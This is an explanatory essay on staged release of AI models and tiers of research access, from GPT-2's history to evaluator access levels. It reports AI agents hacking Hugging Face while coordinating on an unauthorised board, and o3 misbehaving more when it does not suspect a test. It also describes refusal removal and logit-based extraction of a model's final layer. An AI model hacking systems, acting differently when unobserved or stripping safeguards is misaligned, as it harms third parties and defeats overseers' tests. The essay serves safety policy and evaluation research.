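# Staged release of AI models: widening researchers' access as safety evidence accumulates

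## Staged release and the tiers of access

In a staged release, a developer gives people outside the company access to an AI model in steps, deciding before each step whether to proceed. It might start by letting a few researchers send the model questions, later let them retrain it on their own data, and eventually give them a copy to keep. Each step produces evidence about how the model behaves and what people do with it, which the developer can examine before taking the next.

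Staged release matters particularly to outside researchers because developers keep many of their strongest models on their own servers, partly for commercial reasons and partly to prevent misuse, and some safety research cannot be done through a chat window. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published work and interviewed AI researchers, and found that people abandon whole lines of research because they cannot get access to a suitable model. However, the access these researchers want would also let someone with worse intentions remove a model's safeguards or copy it.

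### What is inside a model

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text. Training sets the weights, which hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy can run and change the model without the developer. Running a finished model is called inference. Most people do this remotely, through an application programming interface (API). Their program sends text to the provider's servers, which run the model and send back the answer. At each step of the answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and a sampling procedure picks one. Only some APIs show these probabilities.

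Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, often on a small and specific set of examples, and changes its weights. In hosted fine-tuning, the researcher supplies the data, and both the original and the new weights stay on the provider's servers.

Activations are the values a model computes internally as it processes an input. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed. For example, if an artificial neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 (illustrative numbers) receives the values 2 and 0.5, it computes 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, which is its activation. If fine-tuning moved the first weight to 0.6, the same input would give 0.7. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its outputs, read activations and sometimes overwrite them partway through the computation to see what changes. They also use gradients, which show how to adjust each weight to improve the model's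 score on some objective.

Developers add safeguards against misuse. Some are built into the model's weights, chiefly the trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Others are software around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring that lets staff spot abusive accounts. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine bypasses the filters and monitoring, and can train the refusals away. Developers sometimes make a helpful-only model, a version trained or altered not to refuse, which testers use to measure what the model can do without its refusals.

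### Four tiers, and two ways to widen access

An access tier defines what a researcher may do with a model. Four tiers cover most of the access developers can offer.

| Access tier | What the researcher may do | Who holds the weights | How the developer ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with token probabilities | The provider | Closes the account |
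| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model further on new data, then query the result | The provider | Closes the account and deletes the tuned version |
| Hosted access to internals | Read gradients, and read or alter activations, while the model runs on the provider's machines | The provider | Closes the connection |
| Weights | Run, inspect, copy and change the whole model | The researcher | Has no dependable way to do so |

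Other schemes divide access more finely. Bucknall and Trager separate sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting and modifying, and add a category for background information, such as training data, which a developer can share at any tier. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lays out six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, lists seven, but goes straight from fine-tuning through an API to downloadable weights. It leaves out hosted access to internals, so a reader might conclude that studying a model's internals requires having a copy of the model.

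Researchers also classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, they see only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as output probabilities, and white-box access adds activations, gradients and weights. Hosted fine-tuning fits this scale badly because the researcher changes the weights without seeing them.

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks an access decision into which parts of a model the developer shares, what people may do with those parts, and who gets access. The parts and permitted uses together determine the depth of access, which is how much of the model a person can inspect or change. Breadth is how many people have that access. A public chatbot gives broad but shallow access. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer's premises and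 systems under agreed terms, can have deep access that few others have. A public download of the weights is about as deep and as broad as access gets. Admitting more people to an existing tier is therefore a different decision from giving its current members deeper access, and evidence that supports one may not support the other.

### What a developer can take back

A developer that hosts a model can end query access, hosted fine-tuning or hosted access to internals by changing something on its own machines. It can also repair the model for every user at once. Withdrawal can be quick. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in June 2026, days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive against their use by foreign nationals. Two weeks later the government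 let the company restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

Nobody can do this with released weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a listing, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a motivated person can still find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone adopt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem, because the risks cross borders and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

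A dangerous flaw can remain exploitable for much longer when a model's weights are public than when the model is hosted. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a flaw is discovered four weeks after release and the developer needs another week to respond. If the model is hosted, the exposure lasts five weeks. If the weights are public and the model stays useful to an attacker for two years, it lasts 104 weeks, about twenty times as long. The ratio falls if other models soon give attackers the same capabilities, and it doesn't measure how likely the flaw was.

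Sending weights only to selected researchers provides partial control over access at best. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloadable systems because recipients can share the files within their own circles and the developer cannot fully monitor them, though gating still creates some barrier. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after the company offered it to approved researchers.

Control over the servers also creates risks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares release policies mathematically. In its model, releasing open weights causes a one-time loss because copied parameters cannot be recalled, but hosted systems can also cause lasting losses, for instance through a compromise of the provider or political capture. Cybersecurity experts who saw no factual basis for the June shutdown criticized it. A researcher halfway through a study of Fable 5 would have lost access to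 the model whether or not the shutdown was justified.

### GPT-2 in four instalments

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (weights). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would publish a much smaller version and withhold the largest, for fear that people would use it to produce misleading news and spam at scale.

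The rest followed in order of size. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the sequence as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's May update gives the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the final release to 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

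Larger versions of GPT-2 wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI could study a small version in public use before deciding whether to release the next one. Meanwhile, it gave four partner institutions early access to the larger versions under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the aim was to gain time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and recommends that outside audits of proprietary models take place during a staged release.

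The evidence was mixed. In its closing post, OpenAI cited a Cornell survey in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10: 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the largest version. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the largest model's text. In August, OpenAI had written that a working detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. A less accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. For example, if one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine text, about five in six of the posts it flags were written by people.

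OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the weights protected less than it had in February. That judgement was reasonable, but OpenAI made it at the end of the process. In its earlier posts, OpenAI listed factors it would weigh and warned that a partner's findings or malicious use could change the plan, but it didn't say how much of either would be enough. A criterion for moving up is a condition, stated in advance, that the developer must meet before the next access tier opens. GPT-2's staged release had no such criteria. Its public stages also differed in model size rather than access tier, since each one released weights, and OpenAI could not have reversed any of them.

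MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers saw OpenAI's approach as a smart precaution and others saw it as a publicity stunt.

### From publishing models to lending them

OpenAI chose a different tier of access for GPT-3, its next large language model. On 11 June 2020 it opened an API in private beta and kept the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave commercial reasons for this, saying that the API would bring in revenue and that few outsiders could afford to run such large models themselves. It also gave a safety reason, arguing that the uses of its models were hard to predict, so it felt "inherently safer to release them via an API and broaden access over time". Misuse did prove hard to predict. After two years of running the service, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it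 had feared most.

Other large developers also kept their models closed, as Solaiman's timeline of releases up to 2022 shows. But the shift to closed models was never complete. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since published the weights of strong models, and in August 2025 OpenAI released open weights for the first time since GPT-2.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) supplied the theory. Structured access means access through an interface that the developer controls, so that the developer can limit, monitor and withdraw use. Shevlane argues that a model is both information, a file that people can copy, and a tool that people can use. A developer who shares the information has no good stopping point, because the recipient ends up knowing either too little to use the model or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive outputs from their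 chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the last piece of code that it needed to produce text, but users could find substitute code online. Structured access avoids this dilemma because the developer can allow certain uses without handing over the model.

By this standard, GPT-2's release was not structured access. Limiting model size is a crude control because a smaller model is also worse at harmless tasks, and users could freely modify what they downloaded. Hosting a model does not fully protect it from copying either, because a user can train a new model on its outputs, which Shevlane calls model stealing. The developer can only make this harder, for example by limiting the number of queries.

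Shevlane also proposed ways for hosted models to offer more than query access. Developers could vet fine-tuning and run it for users without handing over the model. For interpretability, researchers could upload an analysis tool for the developer to run on the private model and receive the results, or trusted researchers could get deeper access through the interface. These proposals already include the two middle tiers. The obvious objection is that they leave the developer with a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access.

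### What staging means now

Some developers copied OpenAI's method of releasing weaker versions first. In 2019, AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, about the same size as the GPT-2 model that was public at the time.

Others begin with few users. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of partners approved by the US government. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, but it wanted "stronger safeguards and a phased release" partly because it was uncertain about unforeseen risks, especially when the model is combined with other tools (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

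A developer can also begin with fewer functions. OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 through a simple interface and added an API seven months later. In 2022, Stability AI hosted the image model Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. In July 2026, Thinking Machines previewed Inkling-Small and promised the weights after testing, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported.

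All of these count as staged release, and a developer could run any of them on a fixed schedule. Solaiman's definition has the stages unfold "over a predetermined amount of time". But time alone is a weak reason to widen access, since a month without reported problems may only mean that nobody looked for them. Kembery and colleagues want developers to publish criteria for widening access and for reducing it, and Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* sets the aim of choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. Both leave whoever runs the release with the difficult task of deciding what evidence should justify each step, from the first query to a copy of the weights.

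## Planning the stages: what access is for and when it should deepen

A developer can't say what evidence should end a stage until it has decided what it wants to learn from that stage. Letting thousands of people query a model will show the developer how they misuse it and where the filters fail. Five specialists who can read the model's activations might find out why it misbehaves, but they will learn almost nothing about what the public would do with it.

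Access can also serve purposes other than studying the model. Defenders need time with a strong model to prepare for attackers who will have a similar one. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* adds that safety researchers outside the companies should get models as good as those company staff use, so that they can apply AI labour to safety work.

### Which research needs which access

The best study of what access researchers need is from 2023. Bucknall and Trager gathered 66 safety papers that April and interviewed 12 researchers. Evaluation, which measures what a model can do and how it behaves, needed the least access. Five of the six papers that relied only on an API were evaluations, and none was about alignment or interpretability. Almost three-quarters of the papers on alignment, which aims to make models behave as users want, involved fine-tuning. Interpretability researchers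 needed to read and alter a model's internals, and one interviewee said that for now "you'd need everything". Robustness researchers, who study how models perform under attack and on unfamiliar inputs, relied on fine-tuning and gradients, though the sample included only seven of their papers.

These counts show what access researchers used, which isn't quite the same as what they needed. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 studied a model the company had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers involved that kind of access. The interviews give some evidence of what researchers needed. One academic explained that a project about how models respond to fine-tuning is impossible without a practical way to fine-tune them.

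Researchers also lacked basic information. One published explanations of a model's behaviour that assumed a certain kind of training from human feedback, then learned that the model had never received it. Bucknall and Trager therefore asked developers for better documentation, continued access to old versions after new ones arrive, and families of related models. A developer can offer these at any stage, and without them even a researcher with deep access may draw the wrong conclusion. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) pointed out in *Position* that evaluators also need to keep some test questions from the developer for the tests to stay valid.

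One of the 2023 findings is now out of date. At the time, querying a model was enough for many evaluations, and interpretability tools couldn't handle the largest models. By 2026, Anthropic was using such tools in the safety tests of its strongest model.

### Giving each stage a job

Thinking Machines bases its 2026 scheme on what each group would do with the model. Defenders get early query access to find weaknesses and patch their systems. Vetted defenders also get fine-tuning access to build their own tools. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Vetted safety researchers get white-box access to study how the model fails. The public gets monitored access before anyone can download the weights, which gives the company a chance to see what kinds of misuse might follow.

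The company does not treat these stages as a fixed sequence, and a model may never reach the last one. It also acknowledges that defences improve when more people work with capable models, but that each of those people might misuse them. Widening access slowly doesn't resolve this conflict, because what defenders learn from a model becomes outdated as newer models appear.

Thinking Machines argues for white-box access by pointing out that people know how shallow trained refusals are only because researchers could work directly on open weights. In one study it cites, researchers switched refusals off by removing a single direction from a model's activations. These findings are good evidence that internals are worth studying, but weaker evidence for opening up the internals of a new and stronger model, because they came from models that anyone could download.

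Thinking Machines says it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify each move, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what changes in capability or accessibility should pause it, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready. These are most of what a developer would need to run the scheme, so two companies could apply it to the same model and reach opposite decisions.

Project Glasswing is an example of a defenders-first stage. Anthropic (2026) announced it on 7 April 2026 after concluding that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could reshape cybersecurity. To give defenders a "head start", the company limited access to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project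 Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Glasswing restricted the breadth of access. Its partners could query the model and point it at their own code, which is shallow access, but few others could. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), published eight weeks later, reported that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, on condition that they met its security requirements.

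The 10,000 flaws found are strong evidence that defenders could use the model, although finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it. They give little reason to believe that the next 150 organisations would keep their access secure, so the security requirements matter. Defenders also keep their head start only until someone else has an equally good model.

Anthropic later widened access by changing the safeguards. According to the wiki page *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the public Claude Fable 5.1 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model. The public version declines high-risk cybersecurity and life-science requests or passes them to other models, and the restricted version relaxes these limits for vetted users.

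### Should depth wait for proof of safety?

Glasswing leaves open when anyone should get deeper access than queries. A cautious developer might reason like this:

1. The deeper the access, the more harm a person can do with it.
2. Some of that harm outlasts the access. The developer can close an account, but it can't make anyone forget what they learned.
3. Shallow tests can establish whether a model is dangerous.
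4. The developer should therefore open a deeper tier only after shallower tests have shown that the model is safe.

The first step has good support. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe what deeper access could give away. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. Activations and gradients might let a skilled attacker reconstruct some of its parameters. Researchers who fine-tune a model to get around its safeguards produce data and methods that would help a criminal if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and note that the risk falls when the weights stay on the developer's servers.

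But deeper access doesn't always carry more risk of harm. Charnock and colleagues class queries to a helpful-only model as black-box access, and warn that a malicious evaluator could ask such a model for help with a cyberattack. The evaluator would get more immediate help than someone who could read the activations of a model that still refused. A developer that guards only the deeper tiers could leave its most easily misused model unguarded at the shallowest tier.

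The argument depends most on its third step, that shallow tests can establish whether a model is dangerous. If they can't, the developer would either wait indefinitely for proof or accept a clean result that is only weak evidence of safety.

### When shallow tests miss the danger

The opposing argument starts from that weakness:

1. A model can have dangerous abilities or tendencies that don't show up when testers only query it.
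2. Testers who can fine-tune the model or work on its internals will find some of them.
3. Where there is already reason to suspect danger, missing it would cost more than giving a few testers deeper access.
4. Models under suspicion should therefore get deep testing early.

The best evidence for the first two steps concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 writes out before it answers. When they removed passages about whether this was a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, inserting such passages cut the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing a model's reasoning might disturb it in other ways, but that probably doesn't fully explain the results, because the two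 edits had opposite effects. An outsider who could only send prompts couldn't have run either experiment.

Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview's activations in 6.5% of cases, but the model said it suspected it was being evaluated in only 0.8%, so anyone relying on the written reasoning would have missed most of them.

Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects the results of black-box tests. These figures support a weaker claim, that it is sometimes present and sometimes has a large effect. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would also benefit from deeper access. Anthropic's own staff did the work on Mythos Preview, so the result supports deeper testing more directly than it supports outside testing. Anyone arguing for outside testing also has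 to explain why such tests shouldn't be left to the company that wants to sell the model.

Charnock and colleagues apply the idea of matching depth of access to suspicion by defining three access levels for outside evaluators, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including helpful-only versions and versions from earlier in training; read its written reasoning; switch filters off | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk |
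| AL2 | Fine-tune it on any data; see token probabilities; change how it samples; see how its filters respond | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Read and alter activations; read gradients; fine-tune towards an objective of their own; inspect the filters directly | Step changes in capability, especially when the release decision depends on the results |

The levels also cover information and time. An AL1 evaluator gets the model's standing instructions and a list of its safeguards, while an AL3 evaluator gets full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. AL1 and AL2 give evaluators at least 20 business days and AL3 more, in line with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In practice, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

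Developers can't make up for shallow access by handing over more documents. Charnock and colleagues say that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, is very hard to find through queries, even with the whole training dataset.

Under this proposal, a bigger jump in capability is a reason to give evaluators deeper access, whereas the cautious developer would see it as a reason to hold back. This is sensible because a developer can easily detect a jump, for instance from scores on standard benchmarks. But the paper doesn't specify how large a "significant" jump is, and it leaves it to future work to determine the level of risk at which evaluators need more access. AL3 was also largely untried when the paper came out in January 2026, and outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on any closed model.

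### Tests that come too late

Even deep tests can come too late if they begin just before release. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face, coordinating on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the attack mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI first treated the attack as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

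Outside evaluators had usually tested the final checkpoint, the saved copy of a model that the developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. They also can't show whether the developer's monitoring covers everything its models do inside the company, or how staff respond to warning signs. Apollo wants outsiders embedded in the company with the same access as employees, and it has since announced a pilot at OpenAI (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

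Stix, Pistillo and colleagues had already warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies would use the most advanced systems internally first, so the risks would begin before any release. In July 2026, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, made the point more bluntly in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

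The incident does show that a staged release can't be a developer's only protection, because a test just before release does nothing about a model that the company uses internally and isn't releasing. But it doesn't show that embedded outsiders would have stopped the attack. OpenAI's own staff presumably had all the access Apollo is asking for, and the attack still went on for days. Outsiders got close access only afterwards, when two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

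The incident also supports earlier access more than it supports deeper access. Charnock and colleagues classify querying unfinished checkpoints as AL1, their shallowest level of access. A developer could let outsiders query a model halfway through training without showing them its activations.

### The circle between access and evidence

Together, the two arguments about depth create a deadlock. A developer wants evidence that a model is safe before it gives researchers access to the internals, but for some dangers, only people who can work on the internals can produce that evidence. The developer therefore withholds the access that researchers need to produce it.

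Evaluators face a similar circular problem in developing their methods. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine how a model developed during training, in case it showed signs of scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers don't share) that are no longer visible. The paper describes "a bit of a chicken-and-egg situation" in which companies have little reason to allow this until evaluators have a proven method, but evaluators can't develop one without seeing real training runs.

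Apollo suggests starting with limited access. A developer could run the evaluators' tests on its own checkpoints and send back the results. It could share training data only from the stretch between two checkpoints where the model's behaviour changed sharply, or let evaluators practise on an old training run whose secrets matter less. The work could stay on the developer's machines, with a cap on how much data leaves them. The cap protects training data, which is valuable mainly in bulk, but not an algorithmic trick that someone can explain in two sentences. For such tricks, Apollo relies on confidentiality agreements.

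These steps could break the circle about methods. They help less with the circle about the model, because studying last year's training run won't show whether this year's model is safe.

A developer can avoid that circle by setting a lower standard of evidence for giving ten researchers access than for releasing the model to the public. To justify a deep investigation by a few people, it needs only a reason for suspicion, such as a jump in capability, and confidence that it can contain the risks of the work. To justify wider access, it needs evidence that the model is safe enough for that larger group, which the first researchers can help supply. So it could give a small group deep access early, under tight containment, and widen access later.

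A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when that is worth doing. Suppose each person with deep access has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious leak, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 1% with ten people and about 63% with a thousand. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, and that query tests would catch it half the time. The chance that the model has a flaw that goes undetected is then 5%. If giving ten specialists deep access raises the detection rate to 80%, that chance falls to 2%.

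The developer has accepted a 1% chance of a leak to cut the chance of missing a flaw by three percentage points. This is worthwhile unless a leak would do more than three times as much damage as a missed flaw. If the same improvement took a thousand people, it would be worthwhile only if a leak did less than about a twentieth as much damage as a missed flaw. Adding people uncovers more flaws, but their findings increasingly overlap, and each person adds another chance of a leak.

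The plan has limits. It works only for the hosted tiers, because the developer can't contain a researcher who has the weights. The developer must also contain the model itself. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a misconfigured test environment at Irregular, one of its outside testers, had let models reach the public internet. A few specialists also can't predict what millions of users will try, as OpenAI found with GPT-3, so a developer still needs a stage with broad, shallow access.

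### Why the tiers do not form one ladder

A developer can therefore deepen access, broaden it, or do both. This table shows what the developer might learn, and its main risks, at each combination of depth and breadth.

| Depth | A few vetted people | Anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | What the model can do in skilled hands; risks misuse by those users | How people really misuse it; risks whatever the filters miss |
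| Hosted fine-tuning | How easily safeguards come off; risks a leak of the methods | Which harmful uses people train it for; risks large numbers of altered models to monitor |
| Hosted access to internals | Whether it hides abilities or recognises tests; risks a leak of design secrets | Whether many independent teams agree on how it works; risks attackers using internals to find weaknesses |
| Weights | Almost anything the researchers have the computing power to study; risks a permanent leak | What a whole field can discover; risks misuse that nobody can monitor or stop |

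One combination of depth and breadth clearly exposes more than another only when it is at least as deep and at least as broad. Public query access is broader than letting ten people work on a model's internals, but the ten people have deeper access. Neither ranks above the other, so a developer might reasonably offer both at once. If the developer instead opened each of the four tiers to everyone before starting the next, no researcher could read the model's activations until the whole public could fine-tune it.

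Some early proposals separated how deep access goes from how many people get it. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from GovAI, included special logins for researchers, for example. Bucknall and Trager called a similar idea "differentiated access", with deeper access for the most trusted researchers and shallower access for many more. They proposed that a board independent of the company's own research decide who gets what access, and that each project get only the access it needs.

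UK AISI suggests retesting a model when its developer adds a way to draw new capabilities out of it, such as a fine-tuning API. A clean record in the query tier doesn't show that fine-tuning access is safe, because users in that tier couldn't retrain the model.

### Whether staging adds anything

Stein-Perlman's *Staged release* (2024) doubted that staging was worth much for hosted models. Most new models were only slightly better than the ones before, he noted, so there was little need to make the transition gradual. Staging also seemed "superfluous" if a company tested thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, left a margin for error, made its model hard to manipulate and watched for misuse. He didn't think any company was doing all of this very well yet, and he expected staging to matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. Even then, he asked only that companies first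 release frontier models without fine-tuning or powerful tools for running them as agents, or limit those features to users they trust or can watch closely.

One commenter agreed that staging adds little when a model is no more capable than its predecessors, provided it has no vulnerabilities that somewhat broader testing would reveal. This condition matters because a developer has to find out whether its safeguards are good, and a limited release is one way to do that.

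Another reply, drawn from Glasswing, is that safeguards on one company's model don't fix the world's software, and defenders needed time to do that before other companies' models caught up. The forum post *Proposal*, which proposes making Glasswing's approach standard practice, also credits the programme with warning people in advance about a jump in AI's cyber capabilities.

Stein-Perlman's doubt still holds for small upgrades to a hosted model whose safeguards have already withstood heavy use. A developer could keep the stages for these upgrades very short, or skip them. The same reasoning doesn't apply to open weights, because the developer's filters and monitoring don't protect them.

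## Access through a hosted service: querying and fine-tuning

Researchers can learn very different things from querying the same model, depending on the access they have. One may have an ordinary account, with a cap on queries and filters that block some answers, while another can read the model's full reasoning and work with a version that doesn't refuse. "API access" can describe either arrangement, so a developer that offers it to outsiders commits to very little unless it specifies which kind.

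### The public product and higher limits

Testing the public product suits researchers who want to know what ordinary users can get out of a model, and it exposes nothing that customers can't already reach. It is a poor measure of what the model can do because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, the safeguards can hide the model's abilities. For example, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes classifiers (automatic filters) that check GPT-5.6's answers for cyber and biological misuse while the model is still writing them. These classifiers can delay an answer for several seconds or block it, and OpenAI warns that they sometimes stop legitimate work. A researcher who gets no answer may not be able to tell whether the model was unable to answer, refused, or wrote a good answer that a filter blocked.

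Higher rate limits let researchers ask more questions, which helps them find rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations. A researcher who runs 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The public would encounter it about 100 times in every million conversations. But higher limits also help someone search for a weakness by trial and error, or collect answers to train a rival model.

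### Reading the model's reasoning

Most strong models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Providers usually hide the full text from customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave several outside organisations direct access to GPT-5's chain of thought during testing, to catch scheming and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). If a model gets a question wrong, its reasoning may show whether it tried and failed or worked out the right answer and then gave another. Reasoning can also help testers distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability. It isn't a complete record, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

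The risk of revealing a model's reasoning is mostly commercial. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls reasoning a prime target for people who want to copy a model, because it shows how the model reaches an answer as well as the answer itself. That is a good reason to hide the reasoning from the public, but a weaker one for hiding it from ten evaluators, who need far fewer transcripts than someone training a model. A developer could show evaluators the full reasoning and limit the number of transcripts they receive.

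### Output probabilities and what they gave away

Access to token probabilities greatly reduces the number of queries needed for some measurements. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a certain question 1% of the time. A researcher who sees only the answers must ask about 9,900 times to estimate that figure with a standard error of a tenth of a percentage point. A researcher who sees the probabilities needs only one query, provided the answer is a single token and the model doesn't reason first. If it does reason, each query gives the probability for only one line of reasoning, so the researcher still has to sample several.

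The same numbers used to give away part of the model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models through the ordinary API. Their method relies on the shape of that layer. Just before choosing a token, a model holds its working state as a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is called the hidden dimension. The final layer is a table of weights, **W**, with one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary and *h* columns. Multiplying **W** by the working state gives one raw score, or logit, per token:

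logits = **W** × state

A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. Meta's LLaMA models, for instance, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192. So every list of 32,000 logits that such a model outputs is a weighted sum of the same few thousand columns.

For example, if *h* is 2 and the vocabulary has five tokens, each output is a list of five logits, but every list is a combination of the same two columns of **W**. Once an attacker has two lists that aren't multiples of each other, every later list will be a combination of those two. The attacker can therefore find *h* by counting how many lists it takes before every new one is a combination of earlier ones. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the count stopped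 rising at 2,048. Further algebra on the same lists recovers **W**, apart from some ambiguity that no number of queries can resolve.

No commercial API returned the full list of logits, the model's scores for every possible next token. But some returned the probabilities of the top few tokens and also let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens (logit bias). Researchers combined the two features to reconstruct the missing scores. For under $20, they extracted the whole final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models and confirmed hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo cost under $200, and they estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction beforehand, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

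The damage was limited because one layer is a small part of a large model, though the hidden dimension is a clue to the model's total size, which companies often keep secret. The researchers' accompanying post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says that the attack probably can't be extended to the whole model, because it depends on a purely linear step and the earlier layers aren't linear. A developer worried about misuse should therefore treat this leak as much less serious than the loss of the full weights.

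The researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted the use of probabilities and logit bias together, which makes the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable. Logit bias mattered most, because Carlini and colleagues also devised an attack on services that offer it without showing probabilities. A developer should therefore check even a small setting like this for leaks before offering it.

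Smaller leaks remained. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified which number format a model used internally from only 20 probabilities returned by a single call, a detail of more interest to competitors than to criminals. GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one.

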